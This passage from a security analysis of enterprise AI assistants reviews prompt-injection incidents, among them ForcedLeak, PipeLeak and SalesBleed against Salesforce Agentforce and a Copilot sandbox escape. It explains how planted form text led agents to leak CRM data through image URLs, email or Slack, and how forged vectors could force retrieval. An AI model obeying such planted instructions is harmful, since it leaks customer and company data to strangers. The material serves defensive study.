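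The sandbox escape is particularly awkward for Microsoft because it had promised in its documentation that the sandbox was completely isolated from the network. On 6 August, while Cato was sending its own reports to Microsoft, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described how Rubrik's team had also escaped. The two teams may have used different flaws, since Microsoft had patched the one behind ChatMate in June.

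Even so, nobody has published the numbers needed to support the claim of "too little progress". Microsoft or an outside tester could measure progress by sending Copilot the same malicious emails every few months and counting how often it follows their instructions, whether or not data can get out. Cato's researchers could have found three working attacks by trying long enough even if that rate had fallen from 90 per cent to 5 per cent.

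They could also try far more often than in 2025. Antipov describes how AI agents, under the researchers' direction, wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. A team with such agents might have found just as many flaws in the Copilot of 2025. Attackers can use the same method without having to report what they find.

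## Public web forms: ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Companies put public web forms online for strangers to fill in, so an attacker can use one without knowing an employee's address or getting past a spam filter, as an email attack would require. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep track of customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets a company create a form for leads, or potential customers, and saves each entry in the CRM. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill in these forms.

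Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with this data. In July 2025 Noma Security, which also discovered GeminiJack, found that one form entry could make an Agentforce agent send other leads' email addresses to whoever submitted it. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak.

### From the form to an employee's screen

*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's report, which lists the form's length limits. The first name and company fields accept 40 characters each, and the last name and email fields accept 80. The description field accepts 42,000, or roughly 7,000 words of English. Noma chose the description field because it had room for multi-step instructions, but the text in the demonstration was only about 400 characters long, so a 1,000-character limit would not have stopped the attack.

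Noma's researchers also asked Agentforce what colour red and yellow make, and took its answer as a sign that the agent had too few limits on its subject matter. That seems a minor point, because the theft depended on a question about leads, which a sales agent has to be able to answer.

The attacker's text sat in the database until an employee asked about the lead. Unlike in the attacks on Slack AI and Copilot, the attacker didn't have to guess the victim's question or outrank other documents, because the employee asked for the lead by a name the attacker had chosen. Companies also want their staff to look at every new lead, since a neglected one may be a lost sale.

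In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to check a particular lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The Hacker News (2025) calls this a standard query, and it is plausible for a sales office. But it helped the attacker by telling the agent to act on whatever the lead had written. The planted text mixed harmless questions with the harmful request, so the agent could treat all of it as its task. Noma doesn't report a success rate or say whether the attack would have worked if the employee had asked only for a summary.

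The agent looked up the other leads' email addresses and put them into an image URL, the same method used to send data out in GeminiJack and EchoLeak. Salesforce's content security policy permitted images from 22 domains or groups of domains, but one domain's registration had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then loaded the image from Noma's server because the policy permitted the domain name regardless of who owned it.

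Noma's claim that data theft would have been impossible without this bypass may be too strong, because the same policy permitted every address under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent hosting. Noma doesn't report testing that route.

### How a stranger's message became company data

The attacker's text stayed the same from the form to the agent's context, but its standing changed:

| Stage | Where the text is | How people and software treat it |
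|---|---|---|
| The attacker submits the form | The company's website | As a stranger's enquiry |
| Salesforce saves the entry | The CRM database | As a customer record |
| The employee asks about the lead | The agent's context | As data from the company's own system |
| The agent answers | The employee's screen | As the result of the employee's request |

Each of these steps is reasonable on its own, because the form has to save enquiries and the sales agent has to read them to be useful. Together, they let a stranger give the agent instructions, although nobody decided to allow this and nothing in the process required anyone to decide.

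An email's origin is easier to check than a web form lead's, because software can compare the sender's address with the company's own domain. Aim Labs said that companies could set Copilot to ignore external emails. A sales team can't have its agent ignore external leads, because nearly all leads come from outside the company.

A useful provenance label would have to apply to each field separately rather than to the whole record, because one record can mix text from employees and strangers. For example, if a salesperson corrects a lead's phone number and adds a note about a call, the record lists the employee as its most recent editor but still contains the stranger's words. The label would also have to reach the model along with the text.

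### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

ForcedLeak has been described as the AI era's equivalent of cross-site scripting (Dataconomy, 2025). In the stored form of that attack, someone enters code into a form, such as a comment box, and the website saves it. When another user opens the page, the website sends the code with it. The browser runs the code as if the site's programmers had written it, and the code can do whatever that user can do on the site.

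The two attacks work in much the same way. An attacker submits a form entry that is stored in a database, trusted like the other data there, and later acted on with someone else's authority. If the form is public, the attacker doesn't need an account.

The remedy for cross-site scripting doesn't work against prompt injection. Programmers can prevent cross-site scripting by "escaping" text, which means replacing the characters that mark the beginning of code with harmless equivalents, so that the browser displays the attacker's code as text instead of running it. This works because web pages use a small, fixed set of characters to mark code. English has no such characters, and genuine enquiries often contain instructions, as business emails do. Noma advises companies to validate form fields and sanitise outside data. They can do this strictly for a phone number, but for a description they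 can only look for suspicious wording.

Checking whether a fix works is also harder than with a browser, which runs the same script the same way every time. A language model may follow a planted instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next.

One part of ForcedLeak was an ordinary web problem. The agent's answer contained the code for an image, and Salesforce's page rendered it. If the page had escaped the answer, the employee would have seen the code as text, and the browser wouldn't have contacted Noma's server. The agent would still have followed a stranger's instructions, though, and escaping would have kept the page from displaying legitimate images from the agent.

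### Salesforce's fix

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. Salesforce recovered the expired domain and began enforcing an allowlist called Trusted URLs, which prevents agents from sending output to web addresses that aren't on it. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, enforcement was mandatory from 8 September, and administrators had to add any outside domains that their agents needed. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

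The new allowlist is stricter than the old policy, but it partly depends on each customer keeping it up to date, since domains that administrators add can also expire.

Noma gave ForcedLeak a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* mentions an earlier rating of 9.1. If the score uses CVSS 3.1, as EchoLeak's did, it must reflect more than the leak, because a leak alone can score at most 8.6. Noma says that attackers could also manipulate CRM records, but it only read them in its demonstration.

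Others thought the attack was less novel than its severity score might suggest. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that it was a variant of EchoLeak, and Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called it a classic case of data theft through an image. Both descriptions are fair about how the data got out, but getting the malicious instructions in was easier than with EchoLeak.

Salesforce also announced in its *Security Advisories* on 14 and 25 August that agents would ask a person to confirm certain actions, including changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. These confirmations wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only read records and wrote an answer. They are a closer match for research that Zenity, another AI security company, presented the same month. Zenity used customer support requests, submitted through a form or by email, to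 make an agent alter records. The advisories cite the risk of prompt injection but don't specify what prompted the change.

### The form stayed open

In its alert, as quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described Trusted URLs as a control against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", not as a way to prevent injection. Customers could still receive planted text through the form, and their agents could still act on it. Entries from before the fix remained in the database, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions.

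Within a year, two other teams had used public lead forms to steal data from Agentforce. Capsule Security disclosed the earlier attack, PipeLeak, in April 2026. The agent sent CRM data by email, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). An allowlist of web addresses doesn't restrict email recipients. Salesforce called this use of email "configuration-specific", meaning it depended on how a customer had set up the agent. That may be true, but an agent that handles enquiries often has a good reason to send email.

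Zenity disclosed the other attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026, about a year after Noma's report. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how text from a Web-to-Lead form made an agent collect company names and deal sizes and send them out despite the Trusted URLs filter. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the filter mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences. As a result, an image address that the filter should have blocked reached the employee's browser.

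After the data had been stolen, Agentforce could still display a notice that security policy had blocked the content. An employee who saw the notice would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked and would have no reason to report a theft. The malicious lead also stayed in the database, so each new question about it could trigger the instructions again.

The agent in Zenity's test had more access than its task required. It could read Accounts, which are company records, as well as Leads (三村, 2026, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*). If it had been able to read only new leads, it could not have leaked deal sizes from Accounts.

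SalesBleed also had two routes through Slack. In one, the data left through a link preview, a risk PromptArmor had warned about. In the other, Agentforce posted a phishing message in a Slack discussion without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had initiated it. A year earlier, Salesforce had said it was applying its confirmation measure to all standard Agentforce actions. The action that posted the message belonged to a standard set, so Salesforce had either missed it or added it later without the same protection.

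| Attack | Disclosed | Exit channel | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | An image on an expired but permitted domain | Recovered the domain and enforced Trusted URLs |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Email | Called the exit configuration-specific |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | An image that got past Trusted URLs, and a Slack link preview | Repaired the address filter |

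Zenity reported SalesBleed on 1 June 2026. Poireault dates the repair of the address filter to 18 August, while Antipov and 三村 say Zenity confirmed it on 19 August. The last Slack change, which requires a user's confirmation before the agent posts, was in place by 21 September. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used SalesBleed in a real attack.

Blocking the routes by which data could leave was still worthwhile, since Zenity had to find a flaw in the filter, whereas Noma had needed only to register a domain for $5. But each new team could still start from the same form and look for another way to get data out. Salesforce does offer a setting that detects prompt injection in the input. PromptArmor described it as a beta feature and noted that Salesforce appeared to train AI on customer data when a company turned it on.

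### Other forms and tickets

Capsule also found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text in a SharePoint form could trigger an agent's connected actions and send customer data to the attacker's email address. Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-21520, which has a severity score of 7.5. ForcedLeak scored 9.4, but both attacks used a form entry to steal customer data, and much of the difference may come from how the assessors counted the damage.

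GitHub, a website for sharing and developing code, has a similar public inbox, where people report bugs by opening "issues". *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) describes GitLost, an attack that Noma disclosed in July 2026. An issue in an organisation's public code repository could make an AI agent reveal code from the organisation's private repositories. Cross calls the attacker unauthenticated, although opening an issue requires a GitHub account. Anyone can create one for free, and it doesn't give access to the organisation's private code.

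## What enterprise permission systems record, and which writers they omit

The permission lists that connectors copy into the index record who can read each document, so an administrator can't use them to determine whose text can reach the company's assistant. In the attacks on Slack AI, Copilot and Agentforce, the people who planted text were either missing from those lists or listed only as readers.

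### What the index holds beside each item

Microsoft explains that the access control list (ACL) in a Microsoft 365 Copilot connector determines who may view an item. According to Microsoft's *acl resource type*, each entry records whether access is granted or denied, the type of identity (such as a user, a group or everyone) and the identifier of that user or group. An entry has no field for the kind of access, so if Priya may edit a wiki page and Tom may only read it, the connector gives them equivalent entries.

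The item's metadata can hold writers' names. Microsoft offers standard labels for the person who created an item, the person who last modified it and everyone who worked on it. All of these are optional, and Microsoft presents them as a way to make items easier to find. The list has no label for edit rights or for text from outside the company. Microsoft's *Schema enrichment & validation for custom connectors for better relevance & UX* (2025) describes more labels in development, so some may have been added since.

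Connectors can also report activities, for example that a person commented on a ticket at 4.25 pm. These activities are the closest thing to a record of who has written to an item, but Microsoft uses them for recommendations. The Microsoft 365 app doesn't show activities more than seven days old, and a connector can send them but not read them back.

Companies that build their own assistants can use Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers. Microsoft's *Indexing document access control lists (ACLs) using the push REST APIs (preview)* describes the service's permission fields, which hold user IDs, group IDs and the storage container a document came from. A person who matches any one of these fields may retrieve the document. For the container field, Microsoft requires the "Storage Blob Data Reader" role.

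When Azure AI Search indexes a SharePoint site, it can also copy the site's groups, which SharePoint calls Owners, Members and Visitors. Visitors can normally only read, while the other two groups can edit. Azure AI Search puts all three in the same field as every other group, and the index doesn't record which of them can edit. It does keep each group's ID, so a program could look up the group's permissions in SharePoint.

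In Google's Gemini Enterprise, a file's access information contains a single list, named "readers", according to Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources*. A customer could put an author's name in the file's other data, but the access check wouldn't use it.

Amazon's Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, a ready-made RAG service, stores which users and groups are allowed or denied access, according to AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*. By contrast, the connector in Amazon's Q Business for the document-management system Alfresco copies the author into a standard field, and developers can filter chat results by such fields, though only through the programming interface. A developer could therefore restrict an assistant to documents by known employees, if Alfresco recorded the right author.

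| Product | What the index stores about readers | Where a writer's name could go |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors | Users and groups, each granted or denied access | Optional standard labels |
| Azure AI Search | User IDs, group IDs and a storage container | A field the developer adds |
| Gemini Enterprise, for Cloud Storage and BigQuery | One list of users and groups | The customer's own data about the file |
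| Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base | Allowed and denied users and groups | Nowhere in the permission data |

None of these products has a documented standard field for who may edit an item or for whether its text came from outside the company. They do record which system an item came from. Every item in a Copilot connector, for instance, belongs to a named connection, such as "contosohelpdesk" in Microsoft's example. Other companies have started to use this information. Rencore's *External Graph connection* describes a governance tool that warns administrators about connections to unverified websites. The warning covers a whole connection and goes to an administrator, so it doesn't mark which passages in the model's context came from such a website.

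### Why the writers are missing

Permission trimming suited ordinary workplace search because a person looked through the results and decided which ones to believe. A misleading document wasted some of that person's time, but a confidential document shown to the wrong person could do serious damage. Designers therefore concentrated on controlling who could read each document, and RAG systems inherited that approach. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes filtering by document-level ACLs as the common way to authorise access in document RAG. For assistants that query databases, it proposes finer checks by customer, business area and individual field, but these still concern what the person asking may see.

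Bedrock withholds a document if it can't confirm that the user is allowed to read it, for example because of a timeout, but it has no equivalent rule for a document whose writer nobody can identify.

Write permissions are also not copied from the source system into the index. This makes sense for search, because nobody edits a document through a search index. Microsoft's *Understand access controls and data security* tells developers to retrieve the source's permissions and build the ACL from them. The connector often has access to the edit rights at this step too, but drops them because the index has no field for them.

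Copying edit rights would be of limited help in identifying who wrote the indexed text, because those rights only show who may change a document now. If a contractor wrote half of a wiki page and lost access in March, even an accurate copy of April's edit rights would omit the contractor and include hundreds of employees who have never opened the page.

Many people who write text in the corpus never needed edit rights. EchoLeak's attacker sent an email and ForcedLeak's filled in a form, and neither would have been on the resulting item's access control list. The attacker in the Slack AI case was on the list, but only as one of the many members who could read a public channel. When GeminiJack's attacker shared a Google Doc, Google Drive would have recorded its owner, but a plain list of readers doesn't show that one of them is an outsider who wrote the text.

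In SharePoint, an employee can create an "Anyone" link to a file, and if the link allows editing, whoever has it can change the file without logging in. The Azure indexer doesn't support these links or guest users. This is a cautious choice about reading, since people who rely on such access won't get the file from the index. But nothing in Microsoft's documentation suggests that the indexer skips a file because a guest or an anonymous visitor has edited it.

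Synchronised feeds can add writers from outside the organisation. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Create custom connector* downloads every post from a website and converts it for the index, so anyone who can publish on that site becomes a corpus writer. Bedrock's website crawler can't apply ACLs to what it collects because, in AWS's words, "Web content has no permission model." That is true of reading public pages, but websites usually have strict rules about who may publish, and the crawler has no way to copy them.

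Amazon offers one control that could keep out some unwanted writers. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes separate Google Drive settings for a user's own files, files that others have shared with the user, and shared drives. The example turns on only the first. An administrator who did the same would presumably exclude documents shared by strangers, but also every useful document that colleagues had shared in the same way.

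Programs also create content when they copy notices into wikis, turn emails into tickets or save meeting summaries. They usually do this under a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. If a connector takes the author's name from the source system, the index may name the service account and not the person who supplied the words. This depends on the source system and on how the developer mapped its fields.

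The indexing software can itself have write access. The Azure indexer needs its own identity to read SharePoint's permissions, and Microsoft instructs customers to grant that identity either full control of all sites or access to selected ones. An attacker who stole a credential with full control could rewrite any file on the company's sites, even though the indexer wouldn't appear on those files' lists of readers.

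### Five sources in an invented company

Consider Larkfield, an invented company with 200 employees that sells and repairs coffee machines. Its assistant indexes five sources.

| Source | Who may read an item | Who can cause text to appear in it | Writers missing from the ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | All employees | All employees, and suppliers whose product notices a program copies in | The suppliers |
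| One employee's mail | That employee | Anyone with the address | Everyone except that employee |
| Support tickets | 12 support staff | Support staff, customers who write in, and coffee machines that report their own faults | The customers and the machines |
| Customer records | 30 sales staff | Sales staff, visitors who use the public form, and a service that adds company descriptions from the web | The visitors, and the authors of the web pages |
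| A folder on the shared drive | 15 project staff and an outside architect | Ten of the staff, the architect, and the authors of files that staff upload | The authors of the files, and the architect if the connector ignores guests |

For an item d, write R(d) for the people on its ACL and W(d) for everyone who can cause text to appear in it. The writers missing from the ACL are those in

W(d) \ R(d)

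which means everyone in W(d) who isn't in R(d). The opposite mistake is possible too. In the shared folder, five of the 15 staff can read but not edit, so someone who used the ACL as a list of writers would suspect five people wrongly and might miss the architect.

Of the five sources, the mailbox is the easiest for a stranger to add text to, and the wiki is probably the hardest. But an auditor who ranked the sources by how few people can read them would call the mailbox the safest and the wiki the least safe.

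The index may hold even less than the table suggests. Suppose a customer emails Larkfield about a leaking machine. The helpdesk software creates a ticket through a service account called Mail Import, and Marta in support adds a note. The connector then sends the index something like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| ACL | Grant: support group |
| Created by | Mail Import |
| Last modified by | Marta |
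| Text | The customer's email, followed by Marta's note |

The customer's name appears only if the developer added a field for it or the email was signed. Some of this information may be lost when the software splits the ticket into chunks. In Azure AI Search, developers have to copy the ACL onto every chunk because the permission filter works on chunks, but they don't have to copy the names. A chunk containing only the customer's words can therefore reach the model with no information about people except that the support group may read it.

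Copying one more field onto each chunk would be easy, since the developer already has to write the configuration that copies the ACL. Finding the right value is harder, because Larkfield's helpdesk recorded the ticket's creator as Mail Import.

### Writing directly to the index

The writers described so far all go through a source system. A company that runs its own vector database, the software that stores and searches the vectors, also has to ask who can write to the database directly.

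Vector databases store readable text about each vector alongside the numbers, according to Legit Security, which studied publicly exposed AI services. Orca Security, which sells tools for finding such exposures, searched for vector databases open to the internet and found several that needed no password. They contained medical records, national ID numbers and cloud access keys. One held a company's support tickets, in which customers had shared passwords so that staff could investigate their problems. Orca's researchers used those passwords to log in to the customers' accounts on other services.

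Orca's examples all concern reading data. ITPro's *Enterprises beware, your LLM servers could be exposing sensitive data* reports on exposed databases where an attacker could also have modified or deleted data through the ordinary programming or web interface, without exploiting a flaw. Anyone on the internet could therefore have written to the corpus.

Orca reports finding "multiple" open databases but gives no total, so its research can't be used to estimate what share of companies have this problem. It blames weak defaults. Many vector databases were first built for experiments on a developer's own computer, so they come with authentication turned off, and developers forget to turn it on before deployment. Orca compares this to 2017, when researchers and attackers found tens of thousands of open MongoDB databases. The comparison supports Orca's explanation of the cause, but it isn't evidence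 that vector databases are exposed in similar numbers.

Direct access would also remove the main difficulty the attackers in the laboratory tests faced, which was to write text that the embedding model would place near the victim's question. Many vector databases accept a vector and a text separately and don't check that they belong together. The condition for retrieval is then

sim(E(q), v) > s_K(q)

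where q is the question, E the embedding model and s_K(q) the score of the K-th best genuine document, as before, but the attacker now picks the vector v freely. If v is the vector of the exact question, the similarity is 1, whatever the planted text is about. An attacker who doesn't know the embedding model could copy the vector of a popular document, and the planted text would then score exactly as well as that document on every question. Keyword matching or a reranker would make this harder, because both examine the text. So would a database that calculates the vectors itself.

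An attacker could also replace the text stored in a genuine document's index entry without changing the vector. The entry would keep its ACL, its author and its link to the original document, which would still look fine to anyone who opened it. Any provenance label stored in the same database would be equally easy to forge.

Passwords are effective here because, unlike an email inbox, the database doesn't need to accept anything directly from customers or suppliers. Orca's other main recommendation is to keep the database off the public internet, which matters even with a password because the software itself can have flaws. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) describes one in ChromaDB, a popular open-source vector database, that could let attackers run their own programs on exposed servers without logging in. An attacker who controls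 the server could presumably change what it stores. The package has nearly 14 million downloads a month, but many are likely automated, so the number of exposed servers must be far smaller.

Microsoft runs Copilot's index, so users don't manage a vector database. Connectors and other loading programs add items with their own credentials and also supply each item's ACL. In Azure AI Search, a program can set a document's list of user IDs to "all", which lets anyone the search service recognises as a user retrieve it. Someone who stole a loading program's credential could plant a text and choose which users can retrieve it.

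### What OWASP asks for

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, also publishes a top ten for applications built on language models. The 2025 list includes an entry on retrieval in RAG. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives insiders, prompts, initial data loads and unverified data providers as possible sources of poisoned data, which amounts to a partial list of writers. It recommends four kinds of protection.

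"Permission and access control" means keeping different groups' data apart in the vector database. It limits who can read the data, and Larkfield's support group already has it. "Data review for combination and classification" means tagging the data in the index, and its stated purposes are to control access levels and prevent mismatches between sources. A company could also use the tags to record where text came from.

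"Monitoring and logging" calls for retrieval records that nobody can alter. After an attack, investigators could use these to find which planted passage reached the model, even if the attacker had deleted the original document. They couldn't tell from the records who wrote the passage unless the index also recorded its author.

The remaining recommendation, "data validation and source authentication", deals with writers directly. OWASP advises companies to check their documents regularly for hidden code and poisoning, and to "accept data only from trusted and verified sources." To follow the second piece of advice literally, Larkfield would have to close its support inbox and its public form to new customers.

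In OWASP's example, a job applicant submits a CV with hidden white text instructing the model to recommend the candidate, and the screening system does so. A company can't accept CVs only from people it already trusts. OWASP recommends using software that ignores formatting and detects hidden content, and checking every document before it enters the index. Such software should catch white text on a white page, but it would have more trouble with a visible sentence that reads like the rest of the CV.

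OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ranking in August. Prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media, and vector and embedding weaknesses moved from eighth to ninth. Invicti, a security-testing software company, reports that the scope of the entry hasn't changed. The new edition checks the community's votes against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. An attack such as EchoLeak could count as prompt injection rather than as a vector and embedding weakness, so the lower rank doesn't mean that planted documents are less of a concern.

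### Would a list of writers be too long?

It would be impractical for a permission system to list every possible writer. Larkfield would have to list everyone with an email account as a possible writer to each mailbox. An Azure AI Search permission field holds at most 1,000 values, too few to list even the customers of a medium-sized company. A list that included nearly everybody would also be useless for deciding which text to trust.

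The same problem arises with readers, and vendors solved it with groups. A document that the whole company may read needs only one entry for everyone instead of 200. Microsoft's connector ACLs have an identity type for everyone except guests, so Microsoft already separates insiders from outsiders for read access. Larkfield could do the same for writers with three classes: employees, outsiders it can identify, and anyone at all.

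The list also gets shorter if it covers only the people who did write an item. Anyone can email Larkfield, but a given email usually has one sender. If several people contributed to a chunk, the system could give it the least trusted class among them:

class(chunk) = max class(w), over every contributor w

where employees count as 0, identified outsiders as 1 and anyone at all as 2. A chunk containing both Marta's note and the customer's complaint gets a 1 if the helpdesk has confirmed who the customer is. If it hasn't, the chunk should get a 2, for the same reason that Bedrock withholds a document when it can't confirm the reader. Mail Import mustn't get a class of its own, because a program that copies text should pass on the class of whoever wrote it.

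These classes would be crude. Every ticket that starts with a customer's message would count as outside text, as would nearly every new sales lead, so the label couldn't pick out one malicious ticket among thousands of legitimate ones. It also wouldn't help against a dishonest colleague, such as the saleswoman in ConfusedPilot, whose report would be labeled 0. To guard against such a colleague, the company would need the author's name and some idea of which subjects the author is responsible for.

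Some security specialists, including Michael Bargury of Zenity, would instead have companies "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts" (quoted in OWASP's 2026 announcement of the new list). This works even against writers nobody thought to list. However, it protects better against theft than against false information, because an assistant with very little access can still give a manager the wrong sales figures.

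How well a company could assign the classes depends on what its source systems record. A mail server can often verify the domain a message came from. Many wikis keep a history of every edit, so software could identify who wrote each paragraph. A shared drive records which employee uploaded a PDF, but usually not who wrote it, and the author's name inside the file is whatever its creator typed. Larkfield would have to treat a supplier's brochure as text by an unknown writer, even though the drive lists an employee as its owner.

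## Retrieving what the user should not see

A search of Larkfield's index can return documents that the user was never meant to see, even when nobody is attacking the system. The index records authorship poorly, but it should be reliable about who may read each document, because connectors copy that information. Returning these documents leaks their contents and also lets more people plant text, because anything the search returns can end up in the model's context.

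Such leaks can begin at several points. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few specify which form of leakage they protect against. A company needs to know the form of leakage to choose a remedy, since correcting a folder's sharing settings, for example, doesn't help if the program doesn't enforce them.

### Sharing that nobody reviewed

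A leak can happen even when the software works correctly. Suppose a manager at Larkfield saves a plan to close a workshop in a shared folder. A year earlier, someone gave the "everyone" group access to that folder because one colleague couldn't open it. The connector copies the ACL correctly, and permission trimming applies it correctly. A mechanic who asks the assistant about next year's shifts then learns that the workshop is closing.

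The mechanic could have opened the file before Larkfield had an assistant, but would have had to know where to look. A search by meaning can find the plan from a question about shifts. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security experts take this risk seriously. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that can be far more than anyone realises.

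Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, explains how such permissions accumulate. A company grants access for a project and never withdraws it, and the people responsible for the files move to other jobs. Schafer cites the software vendor Syskit's survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK. Of the respondents, 76 per cent said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools that access Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 per cent reported reviewing permissions thoroughly beforehand. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, gives the 43 per cent as a share of organisations that had deployed AI agents, not of everyone surveyed.

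*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports another survey, by CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Both surveys come from vendors with an interest in the subject, and they measure precautions and worries rather than how many documents the wrong people can open.

### Checks that come late or in the wrong place

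Sometimes the source system has the right permissions but the search doesn't apply them, because permissions can change after a connector copies an ACL. Suppose Larkfield moves Tom from sales to the warehouse. If the copied ACL names the sales group, and the search looks up Tom's groups each time he asks a question, he loses access to the sales documents as soon as someone removes him from the group. If the connector replaced the group with a list of its members, Tom keeps his access until the connector copies the list again, which might never happen if it only looks for new or edited documents.

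Deleted documents can remain available in a similar way. The phantom documents in ConfusedPilot lasted about three minutes at most, but a cache, a store of copies kept to save time, can hold a document for months. An assistant might also cache its answer to a director's question and reuse it when a trainee asks the same thing. The trainee then receives the director's information without a search, so there are no search results to trim.

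Another cause is that the search often runs under a service account that is allowed to read the whole index, and a separate program is supposed to apply the user's permissions. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), most teams put this check in the application, where their existing permission code is, although it belongs in the retrieval layer. This advice seems right, because if Larkfield later adds an agent that prepares reports overnight, its developers have to remember to repeat the application's check. If the search refused to run without a user's identity, forgetting the check would cause an error instead of a leak. Microsoft runs every Copilot prompt in the security context of the user who wrote it.

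The timing of the permission check matters too. Suppose the search picks the ten best documents in the whole corpus, and a program then removes seven that the user isn't allowed to read. The model receives only three, even if the corpus holds other useful, readable documents. Someone who can write only in folders closed to the user could exploit this to push genuine documents out of the context by taking their places in the top ten. The search can prevent this by applying permissions before it picks the ten.

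A filter that runs after the model has written its answer cannot simply remove a forbidden file, because the file's contents may already be mixed into the answer. For example, the model may have put a salary from the file into a sentence of its own. Xu and colleagues define disclosure as the release or reconstruction of protected content, so this counts as disclosure, but a filter that looks for copied passages would miss it. By the time the filter runs, the model has also read any instructions planted in the file and may have acted on them.

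### Confidential emails in Copilot

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to emails and files. They can then set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a particular label. The rule applies in addition to the ACL, so an employee can still open a confidential email they wrote, but Copilot should leave its content out of its answers.

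Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using such emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a 3 February advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February, so the fault lasted at least 20 days for some customers. It may have lasted much longer, since the advisory didn't establish when it began.

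After the fix had reached their account, the article's author tested the rule with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft designed the rule to work this way, and according to its documentation, a labelled item can still appear among an answer's citations.

Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible because the emails were in the user's own folders. However, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, says the fault led to privacy breaches.

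Even if Microsoft is right, the fault removed a useful protection. A company that labels an email confidential probably worries less about its author rereading it than about Copilot copying it into a report for someone else. The rule also limits what an attacker can steal. An attack like EchoLeak takes whatever is in the context, which during the fault could include confidential emails that the rule should have kept out.

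The rule has documented gaps even when it works. It doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, and it covers files only if they are stored in SharePoint Online or OneDrive. After an administrator changes a policy, Copilot can take up to four hours to reflect the change.

### Private repositories in Bing's cache

The other incident involved Bing's index of the public web. Lasso, a company that sells security for generative AI, had accidentally made one of its GitHub repositories public briefly. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes what happened after the company made it private again. Outsiders who tried to open it on GitHub got a message that the page didn't exist. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both used Bing. ChatGPT could confirm the repository's name but supplied none of its content, while Copilot returned data from it, apparently because it could read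 the copy in Bing's cache.

To find out how many other repositories this affected, the researchers used a public log to list organisations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024. They checked which ones GitHub no longer showed, then searched Bing for cached pages from those. They recovered content from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets. These are counts of what they found in Bing's cache, and Lasso doesn't report asking Copilot about every repository, so Copilot may have been able to return content from fewer of them.

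Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and considered the caching acceptable. It had a point, because the content had once been public and anyone could have copied it. A company that publishes a key for an hour has to replace it whatever Copilot does. But many companies wouldn't have known that their code was still exposed months after a mistake they had corrected within an hour.

Lasso (2025) says that it notified Microsoft in November 2024 and that Microsoft restricted public access to the cache in January 2025. Users could no longer open the cached pages, but Copilot, which answered their questions, could still read them.

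On 14 January, Lasso used Copilot to recover code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub. The repository belonged to a group that Microsoft had taken legal action against, accusing it of building tools to bypass the safety measures of Microsoft's AI products. Text by people whom Microsoft considered malicious could therefore still enter Copilot's context after its removal from the original site. Lasso didn't test a prompt injection, but an attacker could have used the same delay to create a phantom document by publishing instructions, waiting for Bing to copy them and then deleting the page.

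### Links between records

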